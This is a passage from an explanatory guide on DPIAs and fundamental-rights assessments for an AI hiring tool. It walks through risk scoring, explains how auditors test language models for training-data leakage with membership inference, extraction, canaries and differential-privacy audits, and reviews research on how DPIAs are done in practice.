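| A faulty model update wrongly lowers the scores of 10,000 applicants | 3 × 3 = 9 | The chain tests each update on old applications first | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A leak at the supplier exposes 40,000 applications | 2 × 3 = 6 | The supplier deletes applications after six months instead of twelve | 2 × 3 = 6 |
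| An employee of the supplier finds the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner | 1 × 4 = 4 | The chain's website replaces addresses with a postcode area before it sends applications on | None, if the removal works |

The last risk has the lowest score but the worst consequences. The EDPB warns that a risk may be unacceptable because of its severity alone, however rare it is, so a team that works down the list from the highest score could make a serious mistake by leaving this risk until last. Multiplying likelihood by severity is even less suitable for certain breaches of the law. If the chain never tells applicants about the scoring, the breach affects all 40,000 of them and is unacceptable whatever its score.

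The first safeguard shows why the steps do not run strictly in order. If recruiters open all 40,000 applications, the tool saves less time than the chain hoped, and the team has to return to the proportionality test. The log is also limited evidence, because a recruiter can open an application and reject it two seconds later.

For each added safeguard, the team records who will put it in place, by when, and how the chain will check it after launch. The team then scores each risk again. The drop from 12 to 6 in the first row depends on a forecast of how busy recruiters will behave. Teams are often tempted to give full credit for a safeguard that nobody has tried.

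The scores are also a poor measure of how much the DPIA changed the tool. The EDPB defines the first score, the inherent risk, as the risk with the originally planned safeguards in place. The residual score then accounts for safeguards added later. Suppose the supplier was always going to encrypt the applications, but the team leaves encryption out of the original plan and adds it afterwards. The form will show a large drop in risk, even though the DPIA didn't change the tool.

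### Getting advice and making the decision

Rijo (2026) points out in *DPIA* that the DPO's legal tasks include monitoring DPIAs as well as advising on them. The team records on the form what the DPO recommended and what the team did in response. For example, if the DPO recommends a three-month trial in ten shops and HR agrees to a trial but chooses thirty, HR writes down why.

The field for the DPO's advice comes near the end of the form, so a team might send the DPO a finished document the day before launch. The explainer describes the DPO advising throughout the process, which makes more sense because a DPO who is involved while the contract is still a draft can get the training ban into it. Once the contract is signed, the DPO can only recommend renegotiating.

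The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate". A controller that does not must explain why on the EDPB's form. Job applicants have no union at a company that has not hired them, and the recent recruits who are easiest for the chain to ask all passed the selection. The chain would learn more from rejected applicants or from a disability organisation, whose members might explain why some people write very short answers. The consultation is useful if it leads to a change to the tool or a reason for refusing one.

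A responsible official, such as the managing director, then chooses one of four outcomes:

- rejected: the chain abandons the plan
- consultation: the chain takes the plan to the regulator
- approved: the processing can start
- conditionally approved: the processing can start once the chain has met the listed conditions

The retail chain's director approves the tool on condition that the supplier signs the training ban, the address removal passes a test and the log works. The form has lines for these conditions but no field for confirming that the chain has met them. The chain should add one, because otherwise the tool may launch before the conditions are met. The form also makes explaining the decision optional, which is odd because its purpose is to show how a controller reached the decision.

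The director does not have to consult the regulator because the chain set the threshold for high risk at 9, and no residual score reaches it. If the threshold were 6, three of the four risks would still be high after the safeguards, and the chain would have to consult the regulator or add further protection. Consultation can take 14 weeks, so a team that plans to launch in four weeks has a strong reason to rate a 6 as medium. A low score doesn't protect the controller if a regulator disagrees with it. Rijo notes that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine.

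### Reviewing the assessment after a change

Eight months after launch, the supplier replaces its scoring model with a language model that also writes a summary of each applicant. The chain now has to reopen the DPIA. The summaries may contain invented facts, and the supplier may be sending applications to another company that runs the model. The team updates the description, scores the new risks and records the revision in the form's version log.

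A tool can also become riskier without any change to the software. The EDPB lists changes in the organisation or in society among the reasons for a new assessment. If the chain halved its recruiters' hours, they would have about 22 seconds for each application, and the safeguard against rejecting applications unread would largely fail.

The review can fail because nobody told the right person about a change. The supplier announces the new model in release notes, which go to the IT department, while the DPIA is in an HR folder. The chain could prevent this by requiring the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model and to send the notice to the DPO as well. But the supplier of game-based tests in the ICO's audits showed that knowing about a change is not enough.

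### Adding rights other than privacy

The chain is exempt from the FRIA, but a city council that bought the same tool would need both a FRIA and a DPIA from December 2027. DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, published by a network of Catalan data protection officers, combines the two in one 64-page form.

The council describes the project once for both assessments. It states which stage the AI system has reached, from research to deployment, and whether the project involves any practice that the AI Act bans. It must also answer yes or no to whether less intrusive means, such as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), could get the same results. After the data protection part, which has its own scores for security risks, the council moves on to the other rights that the system could affect.

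The council rates each of those rights on four factors. It calculates likelihood from the probability of harm and the exposure, which is how many of the people concerned could suffer it. It calculates severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort people would need to overcome it. It then combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact on that right, and recalculates that impact after adding safeguards.

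Suppose applicants with dyslexia write shorter answers and get lower scores as a result. The council might rate the probability of discrimination as high and the exposure as low, since most applicants do not have dyslexia. It might rate both gravity and effort as high, because someone who never learns why she was rejected can do little about it. A DPIA should also cover this risk, because Article 35 concerns all of people's rights and freedoms. But a team that thinks of a DPIA as a privacy document can easily overlook it, whereas the joint form has separate ratings for discrimination.

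*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the method. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin who led the Catalan working group, rates each right separately and does not let a good result for one offset a bad result for another. This helps when rights conflict. For example, the council may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to check its tool for racial bias. Collecting it reduces the risk of discrimination but increases the risk to privacy. An average would hide this conflict, but with separate ratings the council has to explain why it chose one right over the other.

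The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its creators. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) and its partners tried it on four real cases, including a decision support system for human resources. APDCAT concludes in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) that assessments need teams with expertise in AI, rights and risk management. The form also lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities as adopters. Their adoption shows that other public bodies find the method usable, but not that it has led anyone to build a fairer system.

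Since October 2026, organisations have been able to download free APDCAT software that takes them through the ratings and produces a report. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, quotes the authority's warning that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Trasarti, Savella and Pratesi (2025), in *A case study of the FRIA project*, used an AI hiring system to test a prototype that supports and partly automates a FRIA. Software like this can do the arithmetic and prevent blank fields, but the organisation still has to supply facts such as recruiters having 45 seconds per application. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the European civil-society group wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing a FRIA to a checklist is dangerous, and a 64-page form makes doing so more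 tempting.

The council will also have to use an official EU questionnaire. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, the draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and organisations must use the final version. The council could still do its analysis with the Catalan method and then transfer the results to the EU form.

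### What the scores can hide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers another way to score privacy risks, using four worksheets. An organisation sets out its goals and legal duties in the first and maps what its system does with data in the second. It scores the risks in the third and chooses safeguards in the fourth.

For each problem that the system could cause people, the team rates the likelihood from 1 to 10. It measures the impact by the harm to the organisation, such as penalties, lost business, damage to its reputation and damage to its internal culture. It rates each kind of harm from 1 to 10, adds up the ratings and multiplies the total by the likelihood. If the retail chain gave the faulty update a likelihood of 4 and harm ratings of 5, 3, 6 and 2, the score would be 4 × 16 = 64.

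Managers can estimate such costs more easily than they can estimate distress or lost opportunities. But the cost to the company can be very different from the harm to people. An applicant who never learns that she missed an interview because of a faulty update will not complain, sue or talk to a journalist, so her loss costs the chain almost nothing. Managers can use the NIST scores to see which problems could hurt the company, but the team needs to judge the harm to applicants separately.

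Multiplying levels on a four-by-four grid has a different flaw, which appears in the chain's table. Suppose the yearly chance is 9% for a leak at the supplier and 12% for a faulty update, and both harms have severity 3.

| | Leak at the supplier | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within a year | 9% | 12% |
| People affected if it happens | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected number of people affected | 3,600 | 1,200 |
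| Likelihood level, using the invented bands | 2 (1–10%) | 3 (10–50%) |
| Score with severity 3 | 6 | 9 |

The leak has three times the expected harm but scores lower, because the two probabilities, though close, fall on either side of the 10% boundary and the calculation leaves out the number of people affected.

The scores are also misleading when the chain chooses safeguards. If the supplier deletes applications after six months, it will hold about 20,000 at any time, and the expected number of people affected by a leak will fall from 3,600 to 1,800, but the score will stay at 6. If testing halves the chance of a faulty update to 6%, the expected number affected will fall from 1,200 to 600, and the score will fall from 9 to 6. A manager who relied on the scores and could afford only one safeguard would choose testing, although early deletion prevents three times as much expected harm.

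Teams can correct for this to some extent. The EDPB treats a very large number of affected people as an aggravating factor that can raise the risk level, but it does not specify by how much. The Catalan method gives exposure its own rating. Mantelero also prefers words to numbers and criticises the fixed bands in other tools. With words, people are less likely to treat a severity of 4 as exactly twice a severity of 2, but a team that sorts risks into "medium" and "high" still has to choose a cutoff between them.

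The result also depends on who does the scoring. If an HR manager puts the chance of a faulty update at 9% and the DPO puts it at 12%, their estimates are close, but the manager would score the risk 6 and the DPO 9. If the same gap remained after the safeguards, whether the chain had to consult the regulator would depend on whose score it used. The EDPB's form has one box for the likelihood of each risk, so it records only the figure they choose. The chain could have HR, the DPO and an engineer score each risk separately before they meet, and keep all three answers.

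The best argument for rough scales is that nobody knows the true probabilities. The 9% in the example is a guess, and changing it to 8.7% would only make it look better supported. A four-level scale gets recruiters, engineers and lawyers to discuss the same list of risks. If one person scores a risk 2 and another scores it 3, discussing the difference can reveal that only one of them knew about the backups. The scores also give an auditor a record to compare later with what happened.

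This is a good reason to hold the discussion, but not to rank risks by multiplying two levels. The chain could keep its scale and add columns for the reasons, the number of people affected and a rough range of probabilities. Rough figures would be enough to put these two risks in the right order. If the chain's estimate for the faulty update is about right, the leak has the larger expected harm unless its probability is below 3%, a third of the original guess.

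## How to test whether a model leaks personal data

The retail chain had to guess the chance of a leak at its supplier, but it can ask for a measurement of a related risk, the chance that the supplier's model reveals its training data. Suppose the supplier trained its new language model on 200,000 old job applications from employers that allowed this. The supplier's documents can show which applications it used, whether it removed names first and who approved the training, but not whether the finished model will complete the opening of someone's CV with her real address.

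Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the training text well. Nobody chooses what the model memorises in the process, and it retains some records more strongly than others. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes such information as "absorbed" in the parameters, where no one can look it up as they would in a database. A DPIA's statement that a model doesn't store personal data is therefore a prediction, and testing it means attacking the model.

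Documents can still show when a test is needed. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs, including names and addresses in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular task) on personal data. The supplier's model has most of these signs, since CVs contain addresses and many people send the same CV to several employers. The CNIL adds that the absence of these signs never rules out memorisation.

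### Membership inference and its two error rates

In a membership inference test, the tester tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar new text, so the tester gives the model the record and measures the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. If the loss is below some threshold, the tester classifies the record as part of the training data.

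This simple version often goes wrong because any model predicts a CV full of stock phrases well, whether or not it was trained on that CV. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models. The tester trains many models of the same design as the supplier's, about half with the CV and half without, and checks which group the supplier's model resembles more.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the tester correctly calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the tester wrongly calls members. Here are two invented tests, each on 1,000 applications that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not:

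| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members called members (TPR) | 550 (55%) | 100 (10%) |
| Non-members called members (FPR) | 450 (45%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 54.95% |
| Share of "member" verdicts that are right | 55% | 99% |

Test B identifies 100 applicants almost with certainty, while Test A gives only weak evidence about any applicant, even though the average accuracy of both tests is barely better than chance. A supplier that reported only "55% accuracy" would hide this difference, so a useful report gives the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

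The 99% in the last row also depends on what share of the applications were in the training data. If only one in a hundred were, about half of the applications Test B flagged as training data would be false positives.

### Does membership inference work on language models?

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models, but many of those scores came from faulty test sets.

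The testers had sorted the records by the model's training cutoff date, treating older text as members of the training set and newer text as non-members, so the two groups differed in more than membership. A tester who did this with CVs could separate many of them without the model by looking for jobs that began in 2026. *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes this point. When researchers split the records at random instead, the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing.

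That left two explanations. The attacks may have been too weak, since most researchers could not afford reference models of that size. Or language models may be trained on so much text, most of it only once, that a typical record has little effect on the model.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of a large collection of web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. The models in the table below were trained on each text only once, and larger models were trained on more text, as is common in practice.

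| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size but never reached 0.7. Of the 1,000 records it ranked as most likely to be members for the 140-million model, 713 were members. The pool held about 7 million members and as many non-members, so the TPR was about 0.01% and the FPR was about 0.004%. The ratio of TPR to FPR was 2.5, compared with 100 for Test B.

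This is fairly good news for models trained on each text only once, but the supplier's model is a different case because companies often fine-tune on a small set of records and go through it several times. Hayes and colleagues tested repetition, though not fine-tuning. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. They also found that larger models were more exposed when the amount of data stayed the same. Their largest model is tiny by 2026 standards, so the low scores in the table are weak evidence of how a commercial model fine-tuned on CVs would score.

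The test's result for an individual record also often flipped when the training data was shuffled differently. An applicant whom the test misses in one version of the model may therefore be exposed in the next, even if the supplier retrains on the same applications.

### Extracting memorised text

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues with the original words. A successful extraction is easy to explain to a manager because the leaked data, such as an applicant's address, appears on the screen. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that ChatGPT once revealed training data when someone made it repeat the word "poem".

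Here too, the tester should compare the results with those for similar texts that were not in the model's training data, because a model can complete "I am a hard-working team" with "player" without having memorised anyone's CV.

A single attempt can also miss memorised text, because language models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Hayes and colleagues applied this to the 713 members their attack had correctly identified. They used the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text as the prompt and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even for the most exposed text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which implies a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000 per attempt. The attacker would also have to know the first 50 tokens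 and recognise the right continuation among the wrong ones.

An attacker may therefore be able to detect that a person's record was in the training data without being able to extract it, so a supplier that tests only for extraction can miss the harm that matters. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer risk from patients' medical histories and where they live. An attacker could use its scores to learn whether someone in the training data has the disease, without recovering any of her file. Knowing that a record was in the training data may be enough to harm a job applicant, if her manager learns from it that she has been applying elsewhere.

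### Planting fake records

Canaries are fake records that a tester plants in the training data. She might write 1,000 fake applications, add a random half of them to the training set and keep the rest out. After training, she checks whether she can tell the two halves apart. Because the split is random, this test avoids the date problem that inflated the earlier scores. She can also inspect every test record without reading anyone's real CV.

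The result depends heavily on the canaries the tester writes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a paper on language models fine-tuned on sensitive data, describes the trade-off. A bizarre canary, such as an application full of random characters, tends to leave a strong trace and shows how bad leakage could be for an unusual record. A realistic canary gives a weaker signal but is better evidence of whether an ordinary applicant's data is safe. In the paper's own method, a language model writes the canaries at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A tester can also plant the same canary several times to see whether a secret shared by a small group would leak.

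Poor canaries make a model look safer than it is. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an algorithm to design canaries for image models, and in some tests the measured leakage was several times higher than with ordinary canaries.

The main drawback is that someone has to plant the canaries before training, so an auditor who arrives after launch cannot use this test unless the supplier retrains the model.

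### What differential privacy promises

All of these tests look for leaks after the fact. Differential privacy limits them in advance. It is a property of the training procedure, and it means that adding or removing one person's data can only slightly change the probability of any result. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data and any set S of possible results:

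P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can raise the probability of any result. An epsilon of 1 allows a result to become up to about 2.7 times as likely, and an epsilon of 4 allows up to about 55 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for cases that exceed the limit. The usual training method limits each record's influence at every step and adds random noise.

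Some definitions of differential privacy protect each record rather than each person. If an applicant sent the same CV to five employers, a per-record guarantee protects her less than the epsilon suggests, so an auditor should check which definition the supplier used.

The supplier's engineers can prove mathematically that their method has a certain epsilon, but a bug in the code can break the guarantee without anyone noticing. An auditor can check by attacking the model. Let S be all the results for which she would call a certain canary a member. If the canary was in the training data, the probability of S is her true positive rate, and if it was not, the probability is her false positive rate. The definition then becomes:

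TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives a minimum for epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and a delta of 0.00001, the fraction is 99.99 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. An epsilon of 2 would limit the TPR to about 0.74% at that FPR, so if the supplier had claimed that epsilon, an actual TPR of 10% would prove the claim false.

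### Why the certified figure is lower

The 4.6 figure depends on the auditor knowing both rates exactly. In the classic version of this audit, she trains the model many times with the canary and many times without it. Suppose she does each 1,000 times and calls the canary a member in 100 of the runs that included it and in one of the runs that did not. That one false positive is very little evidence about the underlying rate, because another 1,000 runs without the canary could easily produce none or four.

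A careful auditor therefore uses the least favourable rates consistent with her results. At 95% confidence for both rates together, the TPR could be as low as 8.2% and the FPR as high as 0.56%. The natural logarithm of the ratio 0.082/0.0056 is about 2.7, which is the figure she can certify. Even with no false positives, she could certify only about 3.1. With ten times as many runs and the same rates, she would reach 3.9.

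*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) puts these confidence limits into the formula. It also divides the 5% chance of error among all the canaries and rates in the audit, because an auditor who tries enough attacks will eventually get a striking result by luck.

### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to check one claim is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, randomly decides whether to include each one in the training data, and trains the model once. She then guesses which canaries were included and may skip any she is unsure about.

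Differential privacy limits how often an auditor can correctly guess whether a canary was in the training data. In the simplest case, where delta is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε / (1 + e^ε) chance of being correct, which is 73% for an epsilon of 1. If she guesses on the 100 canaries she is most sure about and gets 90 right, an epsilon of 1 is very hard to believe, and she can conclude with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 1.6.

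Single-run auditing made audits practical, but its estimates of epsilon tend to be low. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that the method gives a valid lower bound, but the bound does not seem to approach the true epsilon however many canaries the auditor uses, whereas audits that train the model repeatedly can reach it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds from a single run by using the attack's full scores instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses.

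Audits are much better at catching false claims than at supporting true ones. If the auditor certifies a lower bound of 1.6 and the supplier's proof gives an upper bound of 4, the true value may lie anywhere between them, so she has neither contradicted nor confirmed the supplier's claim. If she had certified 5, she would have strong evidence that the code or the proof was wrong.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

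The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, although it still applies to the job applications that an employer feeds into it. This gives suppliers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. Anonymity may also spare them some consequences of earlier violations, because the EDPB considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use.

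The board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, sets a demanding test. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, and of obtaining it through queries, must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, as they would for any other data. A model designed to reveal data about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never pass.

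The legal test covers every person, so average accuracy is misleading in law as well as in statistics. Test B's 100 exposed applicants would be a serious problem for the supplier, even though the other 900 seem safe. But the opinion sets no maximum TPR or epsilon, so regulators have to judge each case. They may expect less testing of a model that only a few employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

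The EDPB also tells regulators to check a claim of anonymity against the DPIA, the DPO's advice, any audits of the design, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. If these documents don't support the claim, the regulator can treat this as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The CNIL expects attack tests for most models trained on personal data. It recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones, and the company can stop once an attack succeeds if it accepts that the model is not anonymous.

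The test may soon become stricter in one respect and looser in another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, would replace guidance from 2014. The trade publication PPC Land reports that under the draft, being able to tell that someone's data was in a training set can be enough to defeat a claim of anonymity. But Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A supplier that holds both the model and the original applications might then have duties that an employer who sees only the scores does not. The consultation ended on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

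### PANAME: a shared testing tool

According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), most companies lack the skills to run these attacks, the research is scattered, much of the code only works in a laboratory, and there is no standard way to write the tests. The CNIL gave these reasons for starting the PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) project, which it announced in June 2025. Its partners are France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

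The partners invited companies and public bodies to try the software in early 2026 and released the first version on 7 December. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about thirty companies had tested it. A user connects a model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and produces a report. The attacks include membership inference and training data reconstruction, and some need only the model's outputs.

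A common tool should make it easier to compare results from different suppliers. It could also give auditors evidence of a design change, which is hard to get from documents. For example, if a supplier removes duplicate CVs and retrains the model, an auditor can run the same attack before and after to see whether the true positive rate fell.

But a supplier could run PANAME once, find no leakage and file the report as proof of safety. The project's partners warn that a negative result cannot rule out leakage. The EDPB likewise accepts a passed test only as evidence that the model resists the attacks the company tried. The tester may have used weak canaries or too few reference models, and someone may later publish a better attack.

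### Who can run the tests, and what they miss

The strongest attacks need reference models and access to values inside the model, which outsiders rarely have. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for testers of the PANAME software, asked applicants whether they could provide each of these. A supplier can provide both if it has the computing power. The retail chain can provide neither, and it doesn't know which applications the supplier used. It could ask the supplier for the TPR at a stated FPR, the number of canaries and the date of the test, since it would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that the model passed.

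The chain can run one test itself. Its contract forbids the supplier to train on the chain's applications, so the chain could submit a few hundred fake ones, hold back a similar set, and later check whether the model scores the two sets differently. A clear difference would be good evidence that the supplier broke the ban, but finding none would prove little, because the chain sees only a score from 0 to 100, which reveals much less than the model's internal values.

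Even a perfect result would cover only what the model reveals about its training data, and the supplier's nightly backups could still leak. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from guessing an applicant's ethnicity from her name, because the model learns that pattern from thousands of other people and would make the same guess if she had never been in the training data. A model with a very small epsilon can also still give a low score to a woman who spent five years caring for a parent.

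## How organisations carry out assessments in practice

Three recent sources suggest that real assessments are often much less thorough than the retail chain's. In March 2025, Hansen, Runge and colleagues surveyed 29 people who work on DPIAs, most of them in large organisations, for *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (2026). Between February and April 2025, Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries for at least an hour each. The ICO's *DPIAs*, part of its 2026 review of automated recruitment, describes the assessments employers had written for their hiring tools.

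Both research teams recruited people largely through professional networks, and Wairimu's team also asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). People who accept such invitations probably care more about privacy than average, so ordinary practice may be worse than these studies suggest. The researchers also did not check participants' accounts of their own work against documents. The ICO examined documents, but it writes of "some", "several" or "most" employers without giving numbers. None of the three sources compares similar projects with and without a DPIA, so they cannot show what effect a DPIA has.

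Earlier research does not settle that question either. Wairimu and colleagues report that a 2024 review of this research by Iwaya and colleagues found contradictory results. Researchers disagreed about whether the methods work, whether the law should require them, and whether an organisation can assess its own project independently. Many of the studies date from before the GDPR. Four of the nine earlier interview studies that Wairimu's team lists did not publish their questions, which makes it hard to work out why the answers differ.

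### Home-made forms and small teams

Most organisations write their own assessment methods, although regulators have offered ready-made ones for years. In the interviews, 14 of the 26 professionals used a method they had developed for their employer or clients. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 26 of 29 respondents used a text template, often one made in-house, and only two used specialised DPIA software.

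An organisation's own form may suit it better than a regulator's, but someone still has to judge the answers. Twelve of the interviewees had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a DPIA was good enough. One pointed out that a template can't ensure the answers are correct, even if it makes people fill in every field. An American privacy engineer had given up on PIAs because they were too superficial, and preferred to model specific threats to a system.

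Some projects are never assessed. Most organisations in the survey use a checklist to decide whether they need a full DPIA. A US consultant told Wairimu's team that a broad question, such as whether a project uses personal data, lets people answer no when the true answer is yes. Specific questions, such as whether it uses names or fingerprints, are harder to answer wrongly. The ICO found that several employers had not realised they needed a DPIA for automated hiring.

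The teams that carry out DPIAs are small, with two to four people in 13 of the 29 survey responses. The ICO describes an employer where one member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the DPIA for a psychometric test used to decide automatically which candidates to interview. Most answers in that DPIA were just yes or no, and the unfinished risk section listed no risks.

Assessors often don't consult the people affected. Only five of the 29 survey respondents had a representative of those people on the team. Of the 21 professionals who discussed this in interviews, 11 said they rarely or never involved the people whose data they assessed. They mentioned cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no reason to do it. Six consulted an employee council, which can speak for staff but not for job applicants. The lack of consultation may help explain why interviewees repeatedly complained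 that assessments concentrate on risks to the organisation.

### What suppliers contribute

In the survey, 25 of 29 respondents ask outside processors for information, and 20 ask them for a list of risks and safeguards. But only 11 involve third parties in describing the processing, and four have a processor on the team. Asked about the biggest challenges, 23 respondents chose the complexity of the processing. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the parts outside an organisation's own systems are probably the hardest to describe.

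Large suppliers often provide a ready-made assessment of their product. An Italian lawyer told Wairimu and colleagues that this saves customers a lot of time, but the US consultant said that suppliers often keep these documents vague on purpose. Even a good one is incomplete, because the supplier does not know how the customer will use the tool. The ICO found that most employers' DPIAs concentrated on the supplier's product but contained little about how it worked or which hiring decisions it would affect.

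Customers with more bargaining power can get more from providers. A Dutch adviser described writing "umbrella" DPIAs, which cover a cloud service in general rather than for one customer, and using them to negotiate with the provider. The adviser has also seen customers use their combined bargaining power to obtain audit rights, so that independent auditors can check whether the provider deletes data when it promised to.

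### After the form is finished

Another employer in the ICO's review used a chatbot to interview candidates and an AI score to decide who went through to the next stage. In its DPIA, the employer identified one very high risk and two high ones, and rated the overall residual risk as very high. It answered "unsure" to the form's question about whether the law on automated decisions applied. It still used the chatbot, without adding safeguards or consulting the regulator.

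A better template might have helped the employer that used the psychometric test, which never looked for risks. It would have done little for the employer with the chatbot, which found serious risks and ignored them. That employer needed someone with the authority to stop the launch. The ICO also found that most DPIAs with an empty or unfinished risk section recorded no advice from the DPO but had still been signed off.

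Five of the people Wairimu and colleagues interviewed said that organisations mostly write DPIAs as an afterthought. A Brazilian data governance manager said that a project can go ahead before its safeguards are finished, as long as the organisation temporarily accepts the extra risk. In the retail chain's scoring, that would mean launching at a risk of 12 with a 6 written on the form. Of the eleven interviewees who explained how they check whether safeguards exist, some follow up regularly, while others have little or no means of finding out.

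The GDPR requires organisations to review a DPIA when the risk changes, and practice here is just as uneven. In the survey, 17 of 29 respondents review a DPIA when the process changes, 15 when the information system changes and 16 at least once a year, while two never review one. Hansen and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, everyone who does not review a DPIA when the process changes is breaking the law. That is probably too harsh, since some changes do not alter the risk, but organisations that review only once a year could miss several updates to an AI model.

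Outsiders seldom see finished DPIAs. Two of the 29 survey respondents publish theirs, and 12 share them with outsiders on request. Five of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication said they publish theirs. One interviewee worried that too much detail would help attackers. A Belgian consultant said finished DPIAs are not even shared inside the organisation and end up forgotten. In most organisations, any pressure to change a system therefore has to come from inside.

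Wairimu's team asked how people handle conflicts between privacy and other aims, for example when more training data would make a model more accurate. Nine of the 25 who answered said they weigh such trade-offs themselves, and seven said they leave the decision to the company. A Polish head of privacy said they block an activity if its risks are too high, and a British adviser said they would stop a project if its overall risk was high. These answers show that some privacy staff have the power to stop work, but the paper doesn't report how often they have used it.

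### What practitioners think they gain

Of the 26 interviewees, 24 named benefits for the organisation. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, and eight said that managers learn from a DPIA what the organisation is actually doing with data. Fifteen saw benefits for the people whose data the organisation holds, but several of these interviewees described what a DPIA should achieve and gave no example of someone it had protected. The interview guide also included a question about whether assessments had led to changes in a system. The answers would have been direct evidence of design changes, but the paper gives no count of them.

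Twenty-three interviewees described organisational or cultural obstacles, such as a lack of staff or managers who saw no value in the exercise. Half had trouble assessing risks or getting safeguards put in place, and seven thought that regulators enforced the rules weakly. In the survey, 17 of 29 respondents chose lack of time as one of their three biggest challenges, but only four chose lack of budget.

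The FRIA will add to this workload. Only five interviewees had carried out one, and several feared what one of them called "assessment fatigue". Combining the assessments could help. The Italian lawyer expected an extended DPIA to save time and money, but the British adviser thought a document covering everything might run to 100 pages. In a combined assessment, people who are short of time are most likely to skimp on considering each right separately.

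One interviewee welcomed the extra assessments, saying that IT staff are reluctant to do the right thing unless someone makes them. There is an older dispute about whether a legal duty to fill in a form can make them do it.

### Symbolic compliance or real influence?

Ari Waldman, an American law professor, argues in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that technology companies turn privacy law into paperwork. He builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how employers responded to US civil rights law. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies and complaints offices, which Edelman called symbolic structures, and courts came to accept these as signs of compliance even where they did little to reduce discrimination.

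Waldman sees the same process in privacy. The law is vague, so the company's own lawyers and the consultants it hires decide what compliance means. They tend to treat privacy as a legal risk to the company, which complete paperwork can reduce. Engineers fill in a form and carry on with their design. A regulator may then accept the form as evidence that the company takes privacy seriously, although the product has not changed.

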